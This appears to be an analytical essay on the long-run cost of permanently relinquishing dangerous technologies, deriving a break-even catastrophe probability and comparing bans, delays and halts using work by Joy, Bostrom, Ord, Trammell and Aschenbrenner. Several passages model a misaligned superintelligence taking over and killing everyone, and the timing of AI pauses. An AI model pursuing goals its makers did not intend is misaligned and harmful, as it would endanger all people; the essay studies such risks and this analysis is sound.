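# The Long-Run Cost of Giving Up Dangerous Technologies for Good

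## What is lost when a technology is given up for good

Relinquishing a technology means giving it up permanently, rather than delaying it until people know how to handle it. Candidates include self-replicating machines, atomically precise manufacturing (building products by guiding molecules into exact positions), digital minds, and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field). The argument for relinquishing such a technology is that it might destroy civilization. The loss depends on how far ahead one counts. A society that abstains goes without some medicines and cheap goods over a few decades, but over the whole future of the reachable universe (every galaxy that a craft leaving now could still reach despite cosmic expansion), it may go without nearly everything of value that could have existed.

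### Joy's proposal

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can replicate, so one runaway replicator can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and protected information, at least for a time. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would let small groups or individuals cause mass destruction. He reported the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent, and added that such figures leave out many horrid outcomes short of extinction.

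Joy considered two other responses to the danger. People could leave Earth, but most would stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Or engineers could build defences, such as the nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere proposed by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, but Joy feared that such a system would attack the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, which for Joy meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by limiting what scientists try to find out. His model was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, followed by the international conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993).

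Joy acknowledged that giving up dangerous technologies would mean losing possible benefits. Genetic engineering might treat or cure most diseases. Drexler's molecular assemblers might bring very cheap solar power, cures for cancer and the common cold, and an almost complete cleanup of the environment. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to become nearly immortal by merging with machines. Enforcement would also compromise privacy, trade secrets and the old ideal of open knowledge, because inspectors would need unprecedented access to commercial laboratories and computer networks. Joy judged these losses bearable, arguing that material needs have a limit and that immortality is only one of several utopias people have dreamed of.

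Max More and Kurzweil soon replied to Joy. More's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's thinking about relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil argued in *Promise + Peril* that one reason to continue technological progress is that a single common misfortune can still mean disaster for a large part of humanity. Losing that progress would do serious harm, but it is the kind of harm Joy had already listed, which falls on people alive now or on their near descendants.

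Joy left out everyone who might live later if civilization spread beyond Earth. The essay discusses settling the galaxy only as an escape route, using von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials at their destination. Joy conceded that this step "will almost certainly be necessary 5 billion years from now". But these probes are self-replicating robots, the kind of machine that worried Joy most, and Joy did not address the conflict.

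### Counting the unlived lives

Walker (2002), in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, announced the first two papers of an online symposium that the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* held in June 2002. Both papers estimate how many potential lives are lost for each century that civilization delays settling the supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way.

Stars radiate energy whether or not anyone uses it, and an advanced civilization could run computers on it. *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, by the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković, estimates how much computing is lost by delay. It divides the energy that 10^12 suns emit in a century by the least energy that physics allows for processing one bit of information at 2.73 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. The result is about 5 × 10^70 bits. If the civilization uses a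 tenth of the energy, and if one human being amounts to 10^23 bits, a figure from the physicist Freeman Dyson, then about 5 × 10^46 fewer lives are lived for each century of delay.

The last step looks wrong because Dyson derived the 10^23 bits from the heat a person gives off in about one second of awareness, and a lifetime contains more than two billion seconds. With that correction, the reasoning supports a figure nearer 10^37 lives, which is still enormous.

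The second paper, *Astronomical Waste* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), appeared in the journal *Utilitas* the following year. It gave the loss its usual name, astronomical waste, which means the value lost while the universe's resources go unused. Bostrom doubted Ćirković's figure because no known mechanism could capture anywhere near that much of the energy. He wanted a lower bound based on machines whose feasibility someone had already argued for in detail, so he multiplied the number of stars by the computing power each could support and divided by the amount one mind needs. A second version of the calculation assumes ordinary biological people instead of computers.

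| | Digital minds | Biological humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stars in the Virgo Supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| What each star supports | 10^42 operations per second | 10^10 people |
| What each person needs | 10^17 operations per second | (already counted) |
| People alive at one time | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10^29 | over 10^13 |

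Converting the number of people alive at one time to lives per century assumes that each life lasts about a hundred years. A century has roughly three billion seconds, which gives the last row after rounding.

The inputs differ in quality. The number of stars is a rough approximation. The figure of 10^42 operations per second comes from Robert Bradbury's manuscript on planet-sized computers and presupposes the advanced molecular nanotechnology Drexler described. The figure for the brain was a typical estimate of the time, and Bostrom adds that simulating the surroundings in enough detail for normal experience would take little more computing power. A thousandfold error in any of these would not affect Bostrom's argument, which depends only on the totals being huge. For judging relinquishment, it also matters that the larger total depends on both atomically precise manufacturing and digital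 minds, so a civilization that had given up either could not reach it. The smaller total requires neither, though it still requires some way of getting people to 10^13 stars.

Bostrom treats unlived lives as lost value, which requires three assumptions. The first is that the lives would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption, since people commonly suppose that present lives are worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably secure at least minimally good conditions. The second is that the value of separate lives adds up, so one person's welfare counts for no less because many other happy people exist. The third is that a life counts the same whenever it takes place.

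A person can accept these premises without being a utilitarian. Someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty reaches the same result as long as those goods add up across people. Bostrom relaxes the second premise further by requiring only that some significant part of the good adds up, even if another part is diversity, which grows more slowly as population rises. He also writes that the conclusion could survive some discounting of the future, but it is hard to see how it could survive a constant yearly rate. At a tenth of a percent a year, a life one million years from now counts for about 10^-434 of a life today, and multiplying that by 10^38 still gives only about 10^-396.

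The argument also depends on the empirical premise that no other civilization reaches the stars first. Ćirković states this openly. Bostrom considered only one supercluster partly because the larger the region, the less certain it is that significant parts of it would still be unoccupied when humanity arrived.

### Why Bostrom chose safety over speed

Bostrom rejects the argument for hurrying settlement, even though by these numbers settling one second sooner would be worth more than 10^29 lives, which few philanthropic projects could match. By the same numbers, losing the entire future would be far worse than any delay people could realistically cause.

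The comparison takes a few lines. Galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose, conservatively, that a settled supercluster would yield value at a steady rate for one billion years. A delay of D years then loses a fraction D/10^9 of the total. A one-percentage-point chance of losing everything costs 1/100 of the total in expectation. The two are equal when D is 10 million years. Since the usable period is probably longer than a billion years, Bostrom says that one percentage point less risk is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". Any delay that present policy could bring about would last years or decades. A utilitarian who wants to maximize expected welfare should therefore work on reducing existential risk, and speed hardly enters into it. (Bostrom's advice is different for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, who would grow old and die during the wait.)

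Cosmic expansion is a reason for haste because it carries whole galaxies beyond humanity's reach every year. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a century of delay would lose one part in 50 million, and it would take some 50 million years of delay to offset a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk.

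Ćirković saw more reason to hurry. A civilization that has not yet spread is more exposed to every sort of disaster, so settling space later adds risk as well as wasting starlight. The argument is sound, and the added risk can easily outweigh the waste. If a civilization confined to Earth ran even a one-in-10,000 risk of destruction per century, the expected loss from that risk over a century's delay would be 5,000 times the loss from the galaxies lost in the meantime. This doesn't overturn Bostrom's ranking, because the risk still accounts for most of the loss, but it means delay does little harm only when waiting is reasonably safe.

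### When renunciation counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom's 2003 paper defines an existential risk as any threat that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Whether a permanent ban makes the future safer in his sense depends on this definition, and the second half is the part that matters for relinquishment.

Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, refined the concept of existential risk using the idea of technological maturity. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest that anyone could feasibly achieve. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of this whole approach, describes the four kinds of existential catastrophe that this idea implies. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity. It may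 survive but never reach maturity, because it collapses for good, collapses repeatedly, or levels off; Bostrom calls this permanent stagnation. It may reach maturity in an irredeemably flawed form. Or it may reach maturity but be ruined before realizing its potential.

A permanent ban that keeps humanity well short of maturity is a case of levelling off. By this definition it is an existential catastrophe, even if it kills nobody and everyone living under it is content. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom described a case in which a religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, stops technological progress, and uses advanced surveillance to protect its government against revolt. He rated outcomes of this type as much less probable than sudden extinction, and advised keeping them in mind without making them the main concern.

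Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. He sorts such catastrophes into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and unrecoverable dystopia, which means a world locked into a terrible form with little or no value. A peaceful world under a permanent ban doesn't fit this list well, because it wouldn't be terrible, but it still meets the definition if the ban closes off most of what humanity could have become.

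Giving up a technology for good could easily mean losing almost all future human lives if humanity needed that technology to settle space. Cremer and Kemp cite Jason Matheny's low-end estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth. Bostrom's cautious estimate for biological humans living beyond Earth is 10^23 lives a century, or 10^30 over a billion years. On these figures, a future confined to Earth would contain one life for every 10^14 in a future that included space.

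Cremer and Kemp object to this result. It places a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress in the same class as near-term extinction in a nuclear war, and they doubt that many people would accept the two as morally equivalent. Part of the objection fails, because Bostrom's definition puts outcomes in the same class without saying they are equally bad. But anyone who simply adds up lives will find one part in 10^14 hard to distinguish from zero, and a reader who thinks that absurd has some reason to doubt the method. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes separate terms for this reason. Most ethical views would prioritize preventing extinction, while the priority of what the post calls stagnation risks depends heavily on which future developments a person finds desirable, and how desirable.

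A further choice in the definition can reverse the verdict on a ban. The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the options: Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether to define the catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. Take a technology that has a 90 percent chance of destroying civilization and otherwise leads to the best possible future, and suppose that a permanent ban would safely secure a future one fifth as good. The ban closes off four fifths of the potential, which sounds like a catastrophe. It also doubles the expected value, from a tenth of the best future to a fifth. Someone who uses the first definition can call the ban an existential catastrophe and still have good reason to vote for it. (How high the risk must be before a ban becomes the better choice is the break-even probability.)

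### Delay and never

Bostrom's preference for safety over speed supports delaying a technology, even for a very long time, as long as the delay lowers the risk. It doesn't support giving the technology up for good. At Ord's rate, a thousand-year ban loses one part in five million of what humanity could reach. By the same reasoning, a permanent ban loses all the future value that depended on the technology, and where that is a large share of the total, the loss is of the same order as extinction.

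In practice, permanent and temporary bans can be hard to tell apart at the start. A treaty meant to be permanent may lapse within a century and so only delay the technology, while a temporary moratorium may become impossible to undo. The inspection regime that Joy wanted could make a ban irreversible, because powers strong enough to stop secret research anywhere on Earth might also be strong enough to stop a later generation from lifting the ban. If nearly all future value depends on the technology, a one percent chance that a moratorium becomes irreversible reduces expected value by as much as Bostrom's 10 million years of delay.

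A permanent ban may also lose no more than a delay would, if some other technology can do the same work more slowly. Suppose a civilization without self-replicating machines could settle the same galaxies by other means, one million years later. At Ord's rate of loss, it would keep 99.98 percent of the value. If nothing can replace the technology, the loss may be close to total. Going by Bostrom's two columns, a civilization that settled every star in the supercluster but had no digital minds would keep one part in 10^15. The fraction kept, called the retained share, is the value of the best future available without a technology divided by the value of the best future available with it. It can differ by many orders of magnitude from one technology to the next.

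## The break-even probability of catastrophe

Once someone has an estimate of the retained share, one line of algebra shows how dangerous a technology must be before civilization does better without it. Let V be the value of the best future available with the technology, r the retained share, and p the chance that the technology causes an existential catastrophe. Assume for now that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, and that civilization faces the same other dangers on both paths. Developing the technology then has an expected value of (1 − p)V, and relinquishing it has a value of rV. Developing is better when

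(1 − p)V > rV, which means p < 1 − r.

The break-even probability, p*, is therefore 1 − r. If civilization could achieve 99 percent as much without the technology, p* is 1 percent, and a 2 percent risk is too high. If it could achieve half as much, p* is 50 percent. If it could achieve only one part in 10^10, p* is 99.99999999 percent, and developing the technology would be better even if it had one chance in a billion of going well.

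V appears on both sides and cancels. Someone who expects the future to hold 10^30 lives and someone who expects 10^50 will agree on p* if they agree on r. So the huge totals in arguments about astronomical waste cannot by themselves show that a technology is worth a large risk. A technology that raised the number of future lives from 99 percent of 10^50 to 10^50 would add 10^48 lives but still not be worth a 2 percent chance of losing them all.

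The size of the future can affect p* indirectly, by changing r. If people cannot leave Earth without the technology, a larger universe raises V but not the value of the alternative. This effect soon becomes negligible. With 10^16 lives on Earth and 10^30 beyond it, r is 10^-14. Making the universe a million times richer lowers r to 10^-20, which raises p* by only about 10^-14.

Very small values of r also require more confidence than anyone is likely to have. Suppose a technology looks indispensable, but there is a 1 percent chance that a substitute could fully replace it. The expected retained share is then at least 0.01, and p* is at most 99 percent. A 10 percent chance lowers that limit to 90 percent. Whether r would otherwise be 10^-10 or 10^-15 hardly matters, because p* depends almost entirely on the chance that people are wrong about needing the technology.

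### Economists' versions of the formula

Economists who study AI use the same formula with other measures of value. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a world where humans remain in charge and the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year with one where AI takes over and growth is much faster. If the AI is misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend, everyone dies at once and welfare is zero. A planner who cares about total welfare is indifferent between the two worlds when the chance of misalignment equals 1 − W₀/W_A. Here W₀ is welfare without the AI takeover, W_A is welfare with an aligned AI, and the ratio W₀/W_A is a retained share.

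The break-even probability depends heavily on how welfare rises with consumption. The following figures assume growth of 30 percent a year under AI and a discount rate of 3 percent a year on future welfare. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the break-even probability is 45 percent. If welfare levels off towards a ceiling, at a rate the paper describes as realistic, it is 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, apparently because 0.0028 is the figure as a fraction.) With a ceiling, ordinary growth brings people close to the best attainable welfare anyway, so they lose little by giving up the AI.

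Lowering the discount rate from 3 percent to 0.2 percent, which gives the future more weight, raises the break-even probability from 45 to 88 percent if welfare has no ceiling, but lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08 percent if it has one. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept more risk of immediate extinction, but their figures support this only if welfare has no ceiling. A patient planner who believes in a ceiling has little reason to risk extinction, because slower growth eventually leads to nearly the same level of welfare.

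The Stanford economist Chad Jones reached a figure between these. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that people in his simple model would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption. Jones calls this break-even probability an existential risk cutoff. A LessWrong post, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, equates it with what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the Faust parameter.

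Jones's model has a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, which comes to about 33 percent over 40 years. The p in the formula is the total risk over the whole future. If a technology stays dangerous after people have built it, even a constant risk of one in 10,000 a year would leave civilization less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 100,000 years. Someone who thinks such a technology is worth having must therefore expect the yearly risk to fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total below p*.

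### Other dangers

So far the two paths have had equal exposure to everything else that might destroy civilization. They need not. A technology might protect people from pandemics, asteroids or war, or might make wars worse. Let s_R be the chance of surviving all other dangers after relinquishing the technology. Let s_D be the chance of surviving them after developing it, given that the technology itself causes no catastrophe. Developing has an expected value of (1 − p)s_D V, relinquishing has r s_R V, and the two are equal at

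p* = 1 − r × s_R/s_D.

The ratio of survival chances matters most when r is close to 1. At r = 0.99, the technology adds almost nothing to what civilization could achieve. If it also raises the chance of surviving other dangers from 80 to 95 percent, p* rises from 1 percent to about 17 percent. If it lowers that chance from 90 to 85 percent, p* falls to about −5 percent, so the technology isn't worth having even if it could never cause a catastrophe directly. At r = 10^-10, neither change noticeably affects p*.

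Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out a version for dangers that never go away. The paper concerns the life expectancy of people alive today (on which view the break-even risk for superintelligence is 97 percent), but its formula also suits a civilization. Let q₀ be the value of a year without the technology and m₀ the yearly risk of destruction without it, and let q₁ and m₁ be the same quantities after a successful launch. A civilization with a constant yearly risk m lasts 1/m years on average. The expected value of each future is then q/m, and

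p* = 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Suppose a technology does not improve life but cuts the yearly risk from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The civilization then lasts 100 times as long on average, and p* is 99 percent. The same reasoning works against a technology that leaves the yearly risk high. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that high continuing risk sharply reduces the value of later centuries. If the technology would not lower that risk, survival is not a reason to build it.

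This version of the formula is easy to abuse, because an advocate of almost any powerful technology can say that it will protect civilization for good, and assuming a large fall in m is enough to justify nearly any gamble. Other things can also lower the risk. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) notes that a civilization with independent settlements around many stars would survive disasters that would end a smaller one. If people can build those settlements without the technology, m₀ falls and so does p*.

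### Waiting instead

A civilization can also postpone a technology until it is safer, but cosmic expansion will put some galaxies permanently out of reach in the meantime. Ord calculates that a signal leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by about one light year a year. Since volume varies with the cube of the radius, the reachable volume shrinks each year by about three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. This is about three galaxies a year, out of about 20 billion.

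| Years of delay | Share of galaxies still within reach |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | 99.98% |
| 10 million | 99.8% |
| 100 million | 98% |
| 1 billion | 80% |
| 10 billion | 20% |

These shares are nearly the same for any spacecraft faster than about 2 percent of the speed of light. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. The loss from waiting is about one-fifth as large as in Bostrom's 2003 calculation.

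Ord's rate assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. The evidence favours this but doesn't settle it. If dark energy weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, there would be no finite limit on how many galaxies a civilization could reach, and this loss from waiting would largely disappear. If dark energy grew stronger, expansion could tear apart galaxies and even atoms within a finite time, and waiting might be a bad mistake.

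To compare all three options, suppose that developing a technology today carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and that a thousand years of work would cut this to 5 percent. During those thousand years, other dangers have a 10 percent chance of destroying civilization. Suppose also that these other dangers end after the thousand years, or as soon as someone successfully develops the technology. The table gives the expected value of each option as a share of V.

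| | r = 0.99 | r = 0.5 | r = 10^-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Develop now | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Wait 1,000 years, then develop | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Never develop | 89.1% | 45% | almost 0 |

The galaxies lost in a thousand years are too few to affect these figures. Waiting is better than developing now as long as the total risk from other dangers is below about 26 percent over the period, or roughly 3 percent a century. These dangers don't affect the choice between waiting and permanent relinquishment, because both options face them. Waiting is the better of those two if the risk remaining at the end of the wait is below 1 − r. Permanent relinquishment is therefore best here only if r is above 0.95, whereas r would need to be above only about 0.78 if the sole alternative were to develop the technology at once.

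Waiting also lets people learn how large the risk is. Suppose r is 0.5, and the technology is equally likely to carry a 10 percent risk or a 90 percent risk. Without knowing which, developing it and giving it up both have an expected value of 0.5V. If tests could reveal the true risk beforehand, people would develop it in the good case (0.9V) and abandon it in the bad one (0.5V), for an average of 0.7V. Bostrom similarly argues that the best plan for testing AI systems is a rule that responds to the results, and that the tests are worth much less if the people in charge won't act on them. A commitment never to build gives up the gain from testing. The best reason to make one anyway would be that no temporary ban could hold.

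How long should the wait be? Bostrom attributes a minimalist model of this to Binder (2021). At any time, people can deploy a superintelligent AI system. If it works as intended, civilization is safe from then on, and if not, everyone dies. Waiting makes the system safer, but each year of waiting carries a background hazard m, the chance that something else destroys civilization first. The chance of a good outcome from deploying at time t is the chance of surviving until then multiplied by the chance of success:

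e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)).

This is highest when the yearly fall in risk, divided by the current chance of success, equals m. Another year of safety work is worth the added exposure to the background hazard only before that point.

If the deployment risk falls at a steady proportional rate k, the rule becomes: deploy when p = m/(m + k). Take a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a starting risk of 50 percent. If safety work cuts the deployment risk by 10 percent a year, people should wait about 39 years, until the risk is 1 percent, for an overall chance of success of about 95 percent. If it cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, they should wait about 170 years and then accept a 9 percent risk. At 0.1 percent a year they should not wait at all, since waiting is as dangerous as it is useful. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own models, where both very fast and very slow safety progress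 favour an early launch. (His waits are mostly much shorter because he counts the ordinary deaths of people alive today as part of the background hazard.)

With no background hazard, the lost galaxies would be the only downside of waiting. If the risk from the AI system fell by 10 percent a year, people should then wait about 190 years, until it was around two in a billion. Nobody could measure a risk that small, so in practice the decision would depend on when further work stopped producing any detectable improvement. A constant background hazard, however, eventually destroys every civilization. If only the AI system can end that hazard, deploying the system at some point is better than giving it up for good, however dangerous it is. This conclusion depends on the premise that nothing else would ever reduce the hazard.

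The model also sets the danger from the technology during the wait at zero, which is wrong if people have already built part of it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of advancing to a stronger AI system ("step hazard") from the danger of having the current one in use ("state hazard"). A pause stops only the step hazard. An extra month's pause therefore lowers total risk only if it reduces the risk of later development by more than the risk from existing systems during that month.

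In Gan's example, full-speed development takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 15 percent if the computers used for capability research were moved to safety research. Starting such a pause at month 16.7 or later would do more harm than good, because the existing models are already dangerous and little of the risky development is left. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause at any time only adds exposure to risk. These inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. But if they are right, a one-year delay would greatly weaken the case for a permanent ban. Never building is better than full-speed development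 whenever r exceeds 0.25, but it is better than development after the pause only if r exceeds 0.85.

### Bans that may not last

A ban that its authors call permanent may still end. Let u be the chance that people later lift it and develop the technology, and let v be the share of V they can then expect, after allowing for the risk of that later attempt and for anything lost in the meantime. Relinquishment is then worth (1 − u)r + uv as a share of V, and with other dangers equal,

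p* = 1 − (1 − u)r − uv.

If r is near zero, u is 0.1 and the later attempt is safe, p* falls from almost 100 percent to 90 percent. A 20 percent risk of catastrophe in the later attempt would raise it to 92 percent. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of a later, safe attempt is worth ten million times as much as a retained share of 10^-10. So if a technology is indispensable, nearly all the expected value of banning it for good comes from the possibility that the ban won't last. When r is 0.99, reversibility barely matters, because the same 10 percent chance only lowers p* from 1 percent to 0.9 percent.

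The possibility that the ban might end strengthens the case for it only if a later attempt would be safer than the present one. If the later attempt would carry exactly the same risk, then v = 1 − p, u drops out of the equation, and the break-even probability is 1 − r again. The later attempt could also be more dangerous, for instance if the ban broke down during a war and rival states raced to build the technology in secret. With r = 0.5, u = 0.1 and a 90 percent risk in the later attempt, p* rises to 54 percent, so the possibility that the ban might end makes it less attractive.

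Some advocates of bans seem to rely on a high u. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global prohibition on advanced AI. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, yet they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. Their proposal is closer to the waiting option than to relinquishment, and its value depends on whether a later generation could and would lift the ban.

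### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumes that a catastrophe destroys all the value civilization could have had. Suppose instead that a share c of that value survives. Developing is then worth a share 1 − p(1 − c) of V, and with other dangers equal, p* = (1 − r)/(1 − c). With r = 0.5 and c = 0.2, p* is 62.5 percent instead of 50 percent. If c is at least as large as r, no level of risk justifies relinquishment, because even a catastrophe leaves at least as much value as the ban. Outcomes worse than extinction make c negative, which lowers p*.

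The technology's risk may also share a cause with other risks. Let r be 0.9, and let the technology and other dangers each carry a 20 percent risk. If the dangers are independent, p* is 10 percent, which is below the technology's risk, so civilization should give the technology up. Suppose instead that reckless governments cause both dangers, and that the technology would destroy only civilizations that would have destroyed themselves anyway. Then every civilization that survives the technology also survives the other dangers, so s_D is 1, s_R is 0.8 and p* is 28 percent. Developing the technology is now the better choice, although its risk is still 20 percent.

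Danger and value can also be correlated. A technology might turn out to be either modest and fairly safe, with a value of 1 and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, or powerful and dangerous, with a value of 10 and a 90 percent risk. If the two are equally likely, the expected value is 0.95. Multiplying the average value of 5.5 by the average 50 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 2.75, which is too high because most of the value lies in the case that is likely to end in catastrophe.

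Finally, the retained share for one technology depends on which others civilization keeps. If two technologies can replace each other, civilization loses nothing by giving up either one, but may lose almost everything by giving up both. Other technologies are useful only together. Bostrom's 10^38 lives a century, for example, require both atomically precise manufacturing and digital minds. A civilization that had already renounced digital minds would lose none of those lives by renouncing the manufacturing too, though it might lose other things the manufacturing could provide.

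## A complete halt to technological progress

The broadest form of relinquishment would give up every technology not yet invented. Earth should remain habitable for something like a billion years. If civilization stayed on Earth at roughly today's level for all of that time, with about 10^10 people alive at any time and each living for a century, it would contain about 10^17 lives.

An asteroid, a supervolcano or some other natural disaster would probably eventually destroy a civilization that permanently halted technological progress. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the natural risk of extinction is about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilization lasts a million years on average, which is enough for 10^14 lives.

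The best evidence for a figure of this size is how long humans have already survived. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) point out in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that such long survival would be very unlikely if the natural risk were high. At a risk of one in 14,000 a year, *Homo sapiens* would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting its 200,000 years. At one in 870,000 a year (about one in 8,700 a century), the genus *Homo* would have had a one-in-ten chance of lasting its roughly two million years, so the true risk is probably lower than that. This record could mislead, because nobody is left to study a lineage that died out early. But in the simplest model they tried, correcting for this bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if a species needs a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, to become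 capable of science, which they consider implausible.

These limits cover only dangers that early humans also faced. A halted civilization would still have nuclear weapons and know how to engineer pathogens. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), puts today's risk of a man-made existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent a year, to match a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. That may be too high for extinction alone. *Extinction of the human species*, a recent review, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live.

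The table compares a halted civilization with one of biological humans spread across the supercluster. Bostrom cautiously estimates that the latter would have 10^23 people alive at a time, or 10^30 lives over a billion years.

| Yearly risk after the halt | Average span | Lives | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None while Earth is habitable | 1 billion years | 10^17 | 10^-13 |
| One in a million (natural risk only) | 1 million years | 10^14 | 10^-16 |
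| One in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 10^11 | 10^-19 |

So r is at most about 10^-13, and the break-even probability is at least 99.99999999999 percent. Even the first row is generous, since ten billion people may not be able to live on today's technology for a billion years. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an online essay, warns against assuming that a society would stay the same just because its technology did.

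### Whether stopping would be safer

A halt is worth considering only if it lowers the risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that in the long run it may raise it. Their model starts from the hazard rate, the yearly chance that human activity causes an existential catastrophe. The cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, and the chance of never having such a catastrophe is e^(−X). That chance is above zero only if X is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

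In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on which technologies exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. A permanent halt then fixes the hazard rate at its present level, so the cumulative hazard X is infinite and a catastrophe must eventually happen. They ask the reader to imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were repeated enough times, disaster would presumably follow. Faster progress takes civilization through the same dangerous levels of technology but reduces the time it spends at each.

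None of this gives any reason to think that later technology will be safer. The second version of the model supplies one, which is that richer societies buy more safety. A planner decides what fraction x of possible consumption people keep. They give up the rest for safety, through bans on risky production or spending on things like pandemic detection. If A is the level of technology, consumption is A × x and the hazard rate is

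k × A^α × x^β,

where k, α and β are constants. Since α is above zero, new technology raises the risk if policy stays the same. Since β is greater than α, a society that held its consumption steady and spent all the gains from new technology on safety would see the risk fall. Since β is also above 1, each further sacrifice buys less safety than the last.

How much the planner will sacrifice also depends on a constant, γ, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. While society is poor, extra consumption matters a great deal, so the planner sacrifices none of it and the risk rises with each invention. As society gets richer, extra consumption adds less and the future that a catastrophe would destroy becomes more valuable, so the planner starts giving up consumption for safety. The risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner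 call an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the hump-shaped curve that some economists draw for pollution. If γ is above 1, as they think the evidence suggests, the risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain even under the planner's preferred policy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that economic models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth are consistent with the data.

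In their worked example, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in about 25 years and eventually declines by 0.4 percent a year. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by 0.7 percentage points. A permanent halt would reduce it to zero, because the planner spends nothing on safety at today's level of wealth and, without growth, would never start. The halted civilization's chance of having survived would fall below 65 percent after about 430 years. A more cautious society could still make sacrifices for safety. Giving up half of all consumption forever would cut the hazard rate to a quarter, so the civilization would last 4,000 years on average instead of 1,000.

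The answer changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies (Gan's "step hazard") rather than from having them ("state hazard"). If all the risk comes from development, a complete halt is the safest policy, because an experiment that is never run can't cause a catastrophe. The world almost certainly has both kinds of risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a revised version of the paper, concludes that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

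According to a comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, risk may be low now and very high a little further on, so stopping here might be better than going over the peak. This is right over a limited period. If going over the peak meant a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, a halted civilization with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year would have better odds of survival for about 2,300 years, or 2.3 million years if it faced only natural risk. Someone who counts the whole future would still choose to go over the peak, because a civilization that took the 10 percent chance and survived could go on to settle the stars.

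I find no such easy answer in the model to bad policy.

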